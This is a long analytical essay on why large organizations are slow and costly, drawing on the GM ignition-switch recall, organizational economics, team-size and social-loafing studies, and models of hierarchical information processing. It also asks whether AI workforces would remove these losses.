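# Why large organizations are slow and costly, and whether machine workers would change that

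## The question and how to test it

An organization, such as a car maker, a ministry or a hospital, is a group of workers who divide a task and take direction at least partly from authority rather than prices. Large organizations have a reputation for being slow and wasteful: decisions wait for meetings, reports change as they pass up the hierarchy, and proposals need the consent of people with little stake in them. One explanation is that the staff are human, and therefore forgetful, busy and self-interested. Another is that any large group of workers has to spend effort coordinating its work. For most of history nobody could separate the effects of the two, because every large organization had a human staff. AI systems that can do office work, alone or in teams, make the question practical.

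### A recall that took a decade

In 2002 an engineer at General Motors approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. If a driver's knee brushed the key fob, the engine could shut off while the car was moving, and the airbags would lose power too. GM has linked the switch to at least 13 deaths, according to *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (MPR News, 2014). Its engineers knew by 2004 that the Chevrolet Cobalt could stall this way. GM notified NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, of a defect in 619,122 vehicles on February 7, 2014, according to a later consent order (NHTSA, 2014).

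GM spent the first years in meetings. Valukas (2014), who led an investigation for GM's board, told a US Senate committee in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that the engineers did not understand that a stalled Cobalt had no working airbags. They therefore treated the stalling as a nuisance and debated in various committees whether any fix was worth its cost. GM staff used the term "GM nod" for agreeing to a plan in a meeting and then doing nothing about it.

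Reports lost information as they moved through GM. CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) describes how product investigators cut the word "stall" from a 2005 bulletin to dealers because it might attract the regulator's attention. A 2009 presentation that brought the problem to one of chief executive Mary Barra's predecessors covered warranty costs but left out the crashes and deaths. Boundaries between departments also mattered. A Wisconsin state trooper had worked out the link between the switch and the airbags from a single wreck, and GM had the trooper's report in its files from 2007, but MPR News found that no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014. Approval was also slow. In 2013 an outside expert took two switches apart and showed that GM had changed the part years earlier. The recall came ten months later, partly because the committee that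 approves recalls did not immediately learn of the deaths. Valukas tried to establish who had been in charge and gave up. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes his conclusion that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable."

Valukas calls this a series of individual and organizational failures. *The GM switch decision* (2014), by a blogger who signs as Stan, disagrees. The engineer who strengthened the switch in 2006 kept the old part number and later denied the change, so colleagues who noticed that newer cars had no airbag trouble reasonably ruled the switch out. In almost half of the crashed cars that kept a record, the sensor showed the key in the "run" position, which was also evidence against a switch fault. On this account, the trooper got it right because he had fewer facts to reconcile.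 Stan has no special authority, and hindsight distorts both versions. But if Stan is even half right, a good part of the delay came from scattered and misleading information, and a more conscientious staff would have lost much of that time too.

Long delays can happen without danger or concealment. Moishe Lettvin, a programmer, spent a year at Microsoft working on the shutdown menu of Windows Vista, which Lettvin thought should have taken a week. Lettvin's *The Windows Shutdown Crapfest* (2006) estimates that 43 people had a voice in the menu, and that none of the 24 closest to the code had the final say. According to the longer extracts in *Software Development at Microsoft* (2007), Lettvin's code took one to three months to pass through four levels to the shared master copy of Windows, so each team learned what the others had done only weeks later. The Cobalt case is extreme compared with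 ordinary strategic decisions. *How Long Does It Take To Make a Decision*, a study of 150 such decisions, found that they usually took about 12 months and ranged from one month to four years.

Both companies are hierarchies, meaning that each worker answers to a superior and that a common superior can settle disputes between units. Most of what Lettvin describes is coordination cost: the time, messages and errors spent on fitting divided work together, even when everyone wants the same result. The engineer's denial looks more like a principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when someone acts for another, has different aims and cannot be fully observed. (In economics the "agent" is the person who acts for someone else. An AI model running with tools and a task is an "AI agent", always with both words.)

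### Inefficient compared with what?

Calling GM inefficient implies a comparison. In a 1969 essay quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2021), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that economists should compare real arrangements with other real arrangements. He called the habit of comparing them with an ideal the "nirvana" approach. For GM, the easy ideal to choose is a company where everyone knows everything and nobody hides anything. Demsetz accepted that an ideal could serve as a yardstick for all real arrangements, but falling short of it did not prove that any of them was inefficient.

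Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms invest too little in invention and that government should therefore finance it. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account, describes three fallacies that Demsetz found in Arrow's argument. The first was to assume that the grass is always greener, because Arrow had not examined how well government would do the job. The second was to treat every cost of the existing system as a defect, as if remedies were free. Demsetz answered that miners leave some iron ore in the ground because it costs too much to raise, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that. The third was to complain, in effect, that people could be different. People dislike risk and shirk when the employer is not watching, and Demsetz considered those costs like any other.

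A later essay by Demsetz, *The Structure of Ownership*, applies the same reasoning to delegation. Owners who hire professional managers bear agency costs, but delegation raises the value of the firm by more than those costs. So a principal-agent problem inside a company does not prove that the company is badly organized.

Oliver Williamson turned the objection into a test. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, his Nobel lecture, calls it the remediableness criterion: presume that an existing form of organization is efficient unless someone can describe a better feasible one and put it in place with an expected net gain. The cost of the changeover counts. Fabella and Fabella (2016), in *Re-thinking market failure in the light of the imperfect state*, put a version of this into symbols for government policy, and it carries over to organizations. Let W(r) be the welfare that the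 existing arrangement r produces and W(h) the welfare under an alternative h. The textbook calls r a failure whenever W(h) > W(r). If T stands for the cost of installing and maintaining h, the stricter test is

W(h) − T > W(r).

By this standard, some of GM's delay was plainly inefficient. Company policy already required a new number for a changed part, and following it would have cost almost nothing. It is much less clear that GM could have afforded to pay every engineer to read every crash report.

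Williamson's presumption does favor whatever exists. Critics can rebut it by showing that the obstacles to a better arrangement are unfair, but if the only obstacle is expense, the existing arrangement counts as efficient. That verdict depends on which alternatives are feasible, which changes over time. A layer of middle managers may be efficient only until machines can do the work. Similarly, Demsetz's last fallacy is a fallacy only while different workers are unavailable. Any case for using different workers, though, has to include what they cost to build, run, check and correct.

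### Replacing the staff

The question is which of the losses would remain if an AI system replaced each GM employee in 2004, from the switch engineer to the chief executive. This machine workforce would still have to design and sell cars. The facts would start out in the same places: complaints in a warranty database, a wreck in Wisconsin, a redesigned part at the supplier. Regulators, courts and customers would also be unchanged.

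The machine workforce should be free to redraw the organization chart, since GM's chart suited people. *Designing organizations for machine intelligences*, an essay by a former IBM partner, describes the corporation as an accommodation to human limits such as narrow expertise, small working memory and the need for status. If that is right, putting machines into the old boxes would preserve losses that they have no need of. These are the properties that change with the staff:

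| Property | Human staff | Machine workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Human reading and writing pace, for part of the day | Much faster, around the clock |
| Cost | Wages, hiring, years of training for each person | Mainly computing; one training bill spread over many workers |
| Memory | Partial and private; leaves with the employee | Easy to store and share, though each worker can consider only so much at once |
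| Copying | Impossible | One trained model can run as many copies, each with its own context |
| Motives | Pay, career, status, loyalty | Whatever training and instructions produce, intended or not |
| Channels of communication | Talk, meetings, documents | The same, and possibly direct exchange of internal states |
| Similarity of errors | People err differently, so colleagues catch some mistakes | Copies of one model tend to share blind spots |

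The last row may well count against machine workers. If one copy had misjudged the Cobalt's airbags, copies on a thousand committees might have made the same mistake.

A loss can also shrink without disappearing. If machine programmers on Vista had kept the tree, they would still have had to merge their changes upward through four levels, but perhaps in hours. Whether that counts as the same loss depends on whether one measures it in days or as a share of all the work.

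### Five possible causes

At least five things could produce a loss like GM's, and replacing the staff with machines would affect them differently, so asking whether the cause is the people or the size leaves out too much.

Human cognition is the obvious candidate. People read slowly, forget, and decide with part of the relevant information in mind. Economists speak of bounded rationality, which Williamson, following Herbert Simon, describes as behavior that is "intendedly rational, but only limitedly so". Machines have bounds as well, so the experiment exchanges one set of limits for another and doesn't abolish them. Human motives come next: some GM employees told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. (These two causes roughly match the split that the economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo make between failures of bounded rationality and failures of incentives.)

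The division of work is a separate cause. The engineers who knew how easily the key turned did not know what the airbag sensor did when the key turned, so somebody had to put the two facts together. Any workforce that divides up the design of a car has to do this, whether its members are people or machines and however honest they are.

Other losses start outside the organization. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that a 2008 GM presentation told employees to write "issue" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect". Such wording makes sense for a company whose documents may reach a regulator or a jury. Machine workers under the same law would have the same reason to write guardedly, and the same difficulty understanding the resulting reports.

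The rest is bad practice, such as the unchanged part number. Another car maker with as many human employees could avoid that mistake, so neither human nature nor size explains it. Whether an organization of machine workers would avoid it depends on who designs the organization and how well.

It is hard to tell which of these causes is behind a real delay. The former IBM partner recalls that getting even a blog post through the company might take six months, and he blames frictions built into the system. But legal caution, rivalry between departments and habit would each produce the same delay.

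### The case that the losses are human

The clearest argument that machine workers would avoid most of these problems is Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay the podcaster developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Patel imagines a company in which AI systems as able as people do every job, including management. He argues that their advantage comes less from intelligence than from being digital.

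Patel begins with management attention. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees. But the company could run as many copies of an AI version of him as it had chips for, and these could replace all 30,000 middle managers and review every piece of code and every product plan. Patel infers from this that the principal-agent problem inside the firm would also disappear, because every employee would work only toward the company's profit and have the judgment to see what serves it.

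Patel's third claim is that AI firms would communicate better. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialized copies and reabsorb what they had learned through summaries, direct exchange of the models' internal representations, or edits to the model itself. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". His final claim is that such firms could replicate. The writer Gwern Branwen argues that corporations evolve poorly because they cannot copy themselves. Patel builds on this argument, saying that an AI firm could copy a team that works, or the whole company, along with its know-how.

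The claims depend on one another. Thirty thousand copies of a manager would start with the same judgment, but after a week in different departments they would know different things, and unless merging works well, they would have to brief each other much as people do. Identical origins also aren't enough to rule out a principal-agent problem, since copies with different assignments could come to pursue different ends. In a footnote, Patel suggests that the copies might do better to keep communicating in discrete tokens, roughly words, because the narrow channel forces them to compress information into insight. That suggestion is sensible, but it is in tension with the claim of lossless communication.

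Patel makes two larger concessions. The first is that the principal-agent problem between the AI staff and the shareholders would get worse, because the staff would know everything about the firm while the owners would know only about as much as they do now. The second is that internal planning, however good, can drift from reality unless market profits and losses keep correcting it. He says little about demands from courts and regulators.

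He is 25% confident that the essay "roughly describes" how such firms will work. He could hold that view and still think each of the four claims is likely. If the picture required all four, and they were independent and equally likely, each would have a probability of about 71%. They are not independent, but one can fail while the others hold, which is a reason to consider them separately.

### The case that they come with any division of work

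The opposing view starts from organization theory. Puranam, Alexy and Reitzig (2014), in *What's "New" About New Forms of Organizing?*, compared Linux, Wikipedia and the hearing-aid maker Oticon with more traditional counterparts. The comparison is based on a short list of problems that every organization has to solve, which Billinger and Workiewicz (2019) summarize as dividing and allocating tasks, distributing rewards, and providing information. A new form of organization still has to solve all of them, but it solves at least one in a new way.

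*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, extends the claim to machines. It calls the problems of organizing "substrate-neutral", meaning that they arise whatever the workers are made of. As evidence, it reports that the failures in an existing catalog, drawn from 1,642 recorded runs of AI teams, sort almost perfectly into those problems. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) likewise find that AI agents have trouble with coordination, control, delegation and accountability, and look to organization science for remedies.

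The sorting exercise is weaker evidence than it may appear, because categories as broad as "providing information" cover nearly any team failure, and a good fit doesn't show how much the failures cost. Machines could face every problem on the list and solve most of them a hundred times more cheaply, in which case Patel would be right about everything that matters to a shareholder. On the substrate-neutral view, the copies that replace Google's 30,000 middle managers would still have to divide the company among themselves, work out who needs to know what, and choose between conflicting plans. Patel would reply that they are close enough to a single mind for this to take very little time.

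## How slow and costly large organizations are

How much the disagreement between Patel and the INSEAD paper matters depends on how large the losses are and what they consist of. Researchers have measured cost per unit of output, elapsed time, and output per head, and one of these can improve while another gets worse. If ten programmers finish in five months what two would have finished in ten, the customer waits half as long, but the work takes 50 person-months instead of 20. It costs 2.5 times as much, and monthly output per head is 60% lower. A company might still be right to hire the ten if it is racing a competitor.

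### Large firms against small ones

Diseconomies of scale are increases in cost per unit as an organization grows. Few economists have tested for them across whole firms. *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance?* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006) uses data from around 1998 on 784 publicly traded US manufacturers with sales above $500 million. It tests four ways, taken from Williamson, in which size might hurt a firm: workers feel alienated, leaders lose touch, pay can't follow performance closely, and messages get distorted between layers of hierarchy. Companies don't publish figures on any of these, so the study uses labor cost per unit as a proxy for alienation, the company's age and its officers' tenure for leaders losing touch, research spending as a share of sales for the weak link between pay and performance, and the number of hierarchical levels for distorted messages.

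All four rise with the number of employees, and the standardized coefficient between size and the combined measure is 0.92, where 1 would mean that the two move exactly together. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the combined measure tracks the number of levels very closely, and a company with more people nearly always has more levels. The links to performance are more informative. Old companies with long-serving officers grew more slowly (a coefficient of −0.61), and companies whose incentives measured as weak earned less (−0.37). Economies of scale raised profitability (+0.48). The number of levels had no clear effect on growth or profit.

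These proxies are rough. Old companies tend to sell in mature markets, which would slow their growth under any leadership, and research spending lowers current profit however motivated the researchers are. It is still plausible, as Canbäck and colleagues argue, that size brings both savings and losses, that the two roughly cancel over a wide range of sizes, and that the losses exceed the savings only among the largest firms. If so, large companies' profits alone would show little sign of either.

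The disadvantage of size is easier to see in research and development. Canbäck and colleagues review a 1964 article that argued, from 25 interviews with managers, that small firms were three to ten times as productive in development as large ones. Another study they review found that firms with more than 5,000 employees spent over twice as much per patent. To explain the difference, Zenger (1994), in *Explaining Organizational Diseconomies of Scale in R&D*, examined the employment contracts of engineers at high-technology firms in Silicon Valley. Small firms tied pay more closely to performance, so they attracted more capable engineers and got more effort from them.

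Part of that gap comes from able people moving to small firms. When a good engineer leaves a large firm for a small one, the large firm looks worse by comparison, but the engineer's work isn't lost. Machine workers would remove this part of the gap, since large and small firms can run the same model. They might also remove the higher wages that come with size. Large firms pay 10–15% more than small ones for comparable workers, according to one of the studies that Canbäck and colleagues cite. Some economists think the premium compensates for less satisfying work, although the study did not establish that.

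### More people on the same software

Software allows a closer comparison, because one can hold the amount of code roughly constant and vary the size of the team. QSM, a company that sells tools for estimating software projects, has collected records from its customers since the late 1970s. *Software*, a column in Communications of the ACM about the company's 2006 almanac, describes a sample of 564 projects from 31 corporations. Teams of 29 people produced about as much as teams of three and created around six times as many defects. The larger teams finished on average 12 days sooner, a saving of about 5% on a typical project of just under eight months.

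*4 Key Studies on Team Size* (Pendergrass, 2019) describes another QSM comparison, of 390 applications with 10,000 or 20,000 lines of code. One group of projects averaged fewer than four people, and another had nine or more. The larger teams finished about 30% sooner, but they cost 4.5 times as much and made six times as many defects that had to be fixed during testing.

These records come from ordinary projects, where nobody assigned team sizes at random. Managers add people to projects that are hard or already in trouble (which, according to Brooks's law, makes a late project later), so a bad project with 29 people may already have been bad when it had ten. The best projects in the 2006 almanac took one-fifteenth of the effort of the worst. They had much smaller teams, but they also had lower turnover, better knowledge of the application and better management.

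Open-source projects offer far larger samples, because every change is public. For some years, two research groups at ETH Zurich drew opposite conclusions from them. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found that output per developer fell as teams grew in all 58 projects they studied. Didier Sornette and colleagues studied 164 projects and found that in most of them output grew faster than the team. In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) attribute the difference to the choice of projects. They say output grows faster than the team only up to about 30 to 50 developers, and Scholtes's group had deliberately picked projects with more than 50.

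Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, checked this by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. They found faster-than-proportional growth in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects using Sornette's method, and the reverse in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace using Scholtes's. So the method mattered more than the sample. Sornette's calculation seems to have discarded statistically insignificant slopes, which tend to be the small ones. Scholtes's included the first days of each project, when a developer working alone may upload a lot of finished code and so look very productive. Correcting both flaws removed about half of the disagreement.

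Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, built a sample with this dispute in mind. It has 201 projects, spread over team sizes from two to more than 870, and over 100,000 developers. They found a strong fall in output per developer as teams grew. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, then repeated the central analysis with four different tools for extracting the data, and the relationship was negative every time. Their coefficients relate the logarithm of output per developer to the logarithm of team size. For commits (saved sets of changes) the coefficient is about −0.5, so doubling the team multiplies each developer's output by

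2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71,

and the whole team makes about 1.4 times as many commits. For the number of functions in the code the coefficient is about −0.9, and a doubled team adds only some 7% more. The agreement of four tools rules out a quirk in the data extraction. It can't rule out a flaw in the design that all four runs share.

Coordination is the most likely cause of the decline. According to *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), the earlier Scholtes study found that the size of the decline was related to how densely developers edited each other's code. But output per person can also fall without anyone slowing down, because a successful project attracts people who fix one bug and leave. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (Murić, Abeliuk and colleagues, 2019) analyzed millions of open-source groups. According to Gut and Goldman's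 summary, output in teams of under 20 rose faster than team size, though less so beyond ten members, and teams did best when a few people did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally.

### Pulling on a rope

People in a group may get in each other's way, or they may try less hard. The figures for firms and software teams combine both effects, but a series of experiments that began with rope pulling separates them.

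In the 1880s, the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard men could push or pull a load. Comparing groups with individuals was a side interest. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, tracked down his original article, which psychologists had cited for decades without being able to find. One man pulled with an average force of 63 kg, three men together with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg. The force per person was 93% of the solo figure in pairs, 85% in groups of three and 49% in groups of eight.

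The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the losses were roughly proportional to the number of pairs in the group, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n people. Any pair can pull out of step. Taking one man's solo pull as the unit, two men lost 0.14, three lost 0.45 and eight lost 4.1, or about 0.14 to 0.15 per pair. The rule can't hold for much larger groups, because it implies that about fifteen men would exert no force at all. In these smaller groups, though, coordination seemed to explain the whole loss, and Ringelmann had also mainly blamed coordination.

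Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, first repeated the measurement with 102 male students in groups of six. They built a wooden frame with angled footrests, kept the rope taut so that nobody had to hold it up, and recorded the force electronically. Pairs pulled at 91% of the sum of their solo efforts, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%. Most of the drop came with the second and third person, unlike in Ringelmann's figures, perhaps because the apparatus prevented much of the slipping and pulling at odd angles.

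The second study tested whether people pull less hard when they only believe they are in a group. Each of 36 students wore a blindfold and stood at the front of the rope. Behind him stood up to five assistants, who occasionally grunted and swayed the rope an inch or two but did not pull. None of the students suspected the trick. Each student was always pulling alone, so poor coordination could not have reduced the force. Students still pulled at only 90% of their solo strength when they thought they had one partner, 85% with two and 86% with five.

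Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, used noise instead of rope pulling to measure effort. In their first experiment, students clapped and shouted as loudly as they could, and output per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. In the second, students shouted in blindfolds and headphones, which played a recording of six people shouting. This let the experimenters tell a student that the whole group was shouting when that student was shouting alone. Students still shouted less loudly when they believed they were in a group, a drop in effort that the experimenters called social loafing.

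| Task | Group size | Output per person in a real group | Output per person in an imaginary group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, Ingham and colleagues | 2 | 91% | 90% |
| | 3 | 82% | 85% |
| | 6 | 78% | 86% |
| Shouting, Latane and colleagues | 2 | 66% | 82% |
| | 6 | 36% | 74% |

Subtraction gives a first estimate of how much of the loss comes from lost effort. In rope pulling, lost effort accounts for practically the whole loss in pairs and 14 of the 22 points lost in groups of six, about two-thirds. Ingham and colleagues caution that their two studies are not strictly comparable. For six people shouting, lost effort accounts for 26 of 64 points, about 40%, and Latane and colleagues summarize their result as half and half.

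The losses from reduced effort and poor coordination multiply, so subtracting them gives a misleading estimate of what a better workforce would achieve. Six students shouting together each made 74% of their full effort, but the group's output was 36%, so about half of the effort they made was lost when their voices combined. Full effort with the same poor coordination would have raised output to about 49%, while perfect coordination with the same effort would have raised it to 74%. In rope pulling, full effort would have helped more, raising output to 91%, compared with 86% for perfect coordination.

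Acoustics explains some of the loss that Latane and colleagues attribute to poor coordination. Independent voices add in power, so the sound pressure of n equally loud people grows only with the square root of n. Six people making their best effort would produce about 2.4 times the pressure of one person, or 41% of the sum of their individual pressures. This is almost exactly the 40% measured in the first experiment. The sum of six individual pressures is a nirvana in Demsetz's sense, because no group could have come near it however well its members cooperated.

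The exact shares don't carry over to an office, because in both tasks everyone does the same thing at the same moment, whereas most of the coordination in a car company consists of fitting different pieces of work together. But the experiments do establish that lost effort and lost coordination can produce the same decline in output per head as a team grows. An AI system with no aversion to effort would have no reason to loaf, but it could still time its work badly. We therefore can't tell from a chart of output per head against team size how much of the loss would disappear if machines replaced the people.

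### Why large firms can still come out ahead

Large firms often outperform small ones. Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and colleagues, who have scored management practices at more than 10,000 organizations in 20 countries, find that larger firms tend to be better managed. These firms are more likely to track their performance, set targets and promote people on merit. The evidence from software is mixed. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry projects that in most cases could not confidently identify either economies or diseconomies of scale. Larger projects in Java and Visual Basic were cheaper per unit, and only those in the older language PL/I were more expensive. In QSM's data, bigger teams are less productive, but bigger systems are associated with higher productivity, possibly because companies put their best people on their most important systems.

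None of this proves that size is harmless. Good firms grow, so a sample of large firms is partly a sample of firms that were good while they were small. A company can lose efficiency with every layer of management it adds and still beat its small competitors because it started with a better product. Firms that handle growth badly tend to shrink, fail or sell themselves, which removes them from the sample. The economist George Stigler wanted to infer which sizes are efficient from which ones survive, on the reasoning that competition weeds out the rest. Firms of very different sizes survive in the same industry, which suggests that unit costs are fairly similar over a wide range of sizes.

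Comparisons across firms can't show how the same firm would perform at twice the size. Looking only at surviving firms could bias the result either way. It leaves out the losses of firms that grew and failed, but it may also make large firms look sluggish if they are old and their best opportunities are behind them.

### Similar organizations, very different results

Latane and colleagues thought collective work could go well, and they contrasted Soviet collective farms with Israeli kibbutzim. Soviet peasants' private plots made up less than 1% of the farmland but yielded 21% of farm output by value, so the rest of the land produced far less value per acre. The kibbutzim also farmed collectively, yet in 1963 they got 21% more milk per cow than the rest of Israel's herds. The comparison is imperfect because the peasants presumably grew their most valuable produce on their own plots. But better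 data also show wide differences between organizations that do the same work with human staff.

In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), the economist Chad Syverson reviews the evidence from manufacturing. Within a narrowly defined US industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio exceeds five to one. Some of the gap is measurement error, because the data don't capture differences in the quality of inputs and because a plant that can charge high prices looks productive. Even if half of the gap is real, it's large compared with most of the effects of size in this section. The gap could also mislead anyone who evaluates machine workers, because a machine workforce that doubled the output of a 10th-percentile plant would only have matched what people already do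 in a good one.

To test whether management causes productivity gaps between plants, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, ran a randomized trial with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. They stayed at the treated plants for four more months to help introduce practices that are routine elsewhere, such as recording why looms stopped, holding daily meetings about defects and tracking yarn stocks. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, although the firms were no smaller and still had human workers with the same memories and much the same motives.

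Seventeen firms is a small sample, and these plants started from a low level, so the figure is no guide to what a consultant could do for Toyota. The gains were not permanent either. When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back for *Do Management Interventions Last?*, nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers had left, and directors had lacked the time to keep the practices going. The treated plants were still clearly ahead of the others. So the original loss came from bad practice, but human turnover and limited attention then helped to bring part of it back. Machine managers would not resign, and somebody could copy the procedure for recording loom stoppages into every plant at once. (Why good practices spread so slowly between firms is a separate problem.)

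The largest differences come from public works. The Transit Costs Project, a group of researchers at New York University, compared what cities pay for new subway lines. Its 2023 final report estimates that the first phase of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost 8 to 12 times as much as a comparable line would have at the prices of its cheaper cases, mainly Italy, Turkey and Sweden. All three countries build with human staff, and Sweden pays high wages. Labor made up 40–60% of construction costs in the northeastern United States, against 19–30% in the three cheaper countries. The researchers blame overstaffing, but also stations far larger than the trains required, designs that differed from one station to the next, heavy reliance on consultants, and conflicts between public agencies.

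Human nature can't explain a tenfold difference between two groups of humans. Better management alone might not have brought New York's costs down to Italian levels, because laws, unions and the powers of other agencies differ between the two places, and the transit authority controls few of these. Replacing the authority's staff with machines would directly address the overstaffing, but the machines would still have to dig the oversized stations unless they or someone else had the power to change the plans.

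## Limited attention and the time it takes to process information

Researchers who returned to the Indian textile plants found that some good practices had lapsed because the directors had no time to maintain them. Machine managers could have far more time. How much that would help depends on how managers use their attention, which economists have modeled in enough detail to calculate the effects of making managers faster or cheaper.

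Most of these models build on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality. A manager who wants what the firm wants can still choose badly after reading only three of thirty reports. Simon came to see attention as the scarce resource. *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs* (Garicano and Prat, 2011) quotes his conclusion that decisions with deadlines need different systems from decisions that can wait.

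Without limits on attention and processing time, it is hard to explain why a firm has more than one manager. Van Zandt (2002) points out in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* that a single fully rational manager in a conventional economic model can run a firm of any size and respond instantly to news. This is true even if employees have private information and aims of their own. The manager can announce a rule for turning their reports into decisions, design it so that employees do best by reporting honestly, and still decide everything centrally. The firm may have to pay for that honesty, but dividing the manager's job among several people wouldn't lower the cost.

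Copies of one chief executive give Patel's company almost unlimited management attention, so it comes close to having this ideal manager. But the copies would still have to combine what each knew, and Roy Radner worked out how long that takes.

### Adding up 10,000 reports

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, models managers as processors of limited capacity. He judges an organization by how many of them it employs and by the delay between receiving information and acting on it. Cukrowski (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*, describes each processor as having an in-tray and a running total. In one period it can add one item from the in-tray to the total. It can send its total to another processor instantly and for free, but the recipient needs a period to add it in. Processors make no mistakes and have no interests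 of their own. The items could be sales forecasts that the firm needs to sum, or investment projects from which it wants the best, because a processor can compare each project with the best so far, just as it adds each number to a total.

Suppose 10,000 branches each send in a sales forecast. One manager working alone needs 10,000 periods to add them up. If the firm has 100 managers, each adds up 100 forecasts in the first 100 periods. Then 50 of them send their totals to the other 50, who add them to their own in one more period. Repeating this step reduces the number of totals from 50 to 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1. The seven rounds of combining bring the total time to 107 periods.

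With N items and P processors, the delay is roughly N/P + log₂ P. More staff shorten the reading but lengthen the combining. Baniak and Cukrowski (2010), in *Resource Allocation to Information Processing in a Firm*, give Radner's exact minimum, which in standard notation is

delay = ⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉.

The first pair of brackets rounds down, the second rounds up, and N mod P is the remainder after dividing N by P. For 10,000 reports the formula gives:

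| Managers | Periods of reading | Periods of combining | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 107 |
| 2,952 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 13 | 15 |

The first hundred managers remove 99% of the delay. Another 2,852 reduce it to 15 periods, and hiring more can't shorten it further. After one period, a running total can include at most one report. The largest possible total then doubles each period, because one addition can combine only two totals. It reaches two reports after the second period, four after the third and 8,192 after the fourteenth, so including all 10,000 takes a fifteenth.

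The last time savings also take a lot of extra work. Every message between managers is one more item for somebody to read, so the total number of additions is N + P − 1. Going from 100 managers to 5,000 saves 92 periods but raises the number of additions from 10,099 to 14,999, an increase of almost 50%.

The fastest hierarchy, Radner's design, doesn't look much like an organization chart. Everyone starts by reading raw reports, including the top manager, who later receives totals from people of several ranks. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, compare this design with more regular ones. In a flat design, 100 clerks would add up 100 reports each and send their totals to a single boss, who would need another 100 periods to read them, for a total of 200 periods. Schulte and Grüner also let managers sometimes pick the worse of two options, and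 find that the fast design still makes better choices than the regular ones. However, they assume that managers err independently, which might not be true of copies of one AI model.

Machine managers would mainly shorten each round of combining information. If each round has to wait for a monthly committee, 15 rounds take more than a year. If each takes a minute, all 15 take a quarter of an hour. Machines might also need fewer rounds. If a manager can combine ten items at a time, 10,000 reports need at least four rounds, and with a hundred at a time they need two. An AI model reads its input largely in parallel, so one copy with room for all the reports might need only one round. With more reports than that, copies would have to summarize for one another, which would take more rounds. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) generalize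 the minimum delay into an "iron law of delay", under which any single decision can use only a limited amount of data of a given age or newer.

The minimum time applies only to decisions that depend on all the information together. In an example from Van Zandt and Radner, each of n firms has to choose the better of its two projects. With enough administrators, all of them can finish in one period, even if n is a million. If the firms merge and want the best n of all 2n projects, the choice takes more than log₂ n periods, because projects from different firms now compete. Reviewing every piece of code at Google, as Patel proposes, mostly involves separate choices, and enough copies could do it almost immediately. Deciding which of Google's products should get next year's chips is more like the merged choice, and large firms exist partly to make such decisions.

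### When a head office earns its wages

Delay matters because the world changes while managers are adding up their reports. Van Zandt's 2002 paper puts a price on this. A firm consists of n units, which he calls shops, whose needs change from period to period. Above them are tiers of offices. Each office receives a budget of some resource, such as capital, and divides it among its immediate subordinates, using information that has come up from below. Compared with never adjusting the allocation, an office with s subordinates adds

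value = σ²(s − 1)b^L

per period. Here σ² measures how much the shops' circumstances vary, and therefore how much the firm can gain by moving resources between them. An office with one subordinate has nothing to reallocate, hence s − 1. L is the age of the office's information. The number b lies between 0 and 1 and measures how slowly the environment changes: at b = 0.5 information loses half its value each period, and at b = 0.95 it loses 5%.

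For an office h tiers above the shops, with n shops somewhere below it, the age of the information is

L = μ(αh + log n).

A manager takes time μ to do a basic task, and each tier that information and decisions have to pass through adds a fixed delay α. The natural logarithm is Radner's floor again, since it comes from combining information about n shops. At a wage of w, the office costs wμs. The firm's profit is the total value of its offices minus their total cost.

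The firm could always abolish its head office and let the divisions become independent. Keeping the head office makes sense only if σ²(s − 1)b^L is greater than wμs. To find the largest firm that could pass this test, Van Zandt sets μ = 1 and makes two generous simplifications. He ignores the fixed delay per tier, and he treats s − 1 as if it were s. What remains is b^(log n) > w/σ², which rearranges to

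n < (w/σ²)^(1/log b).

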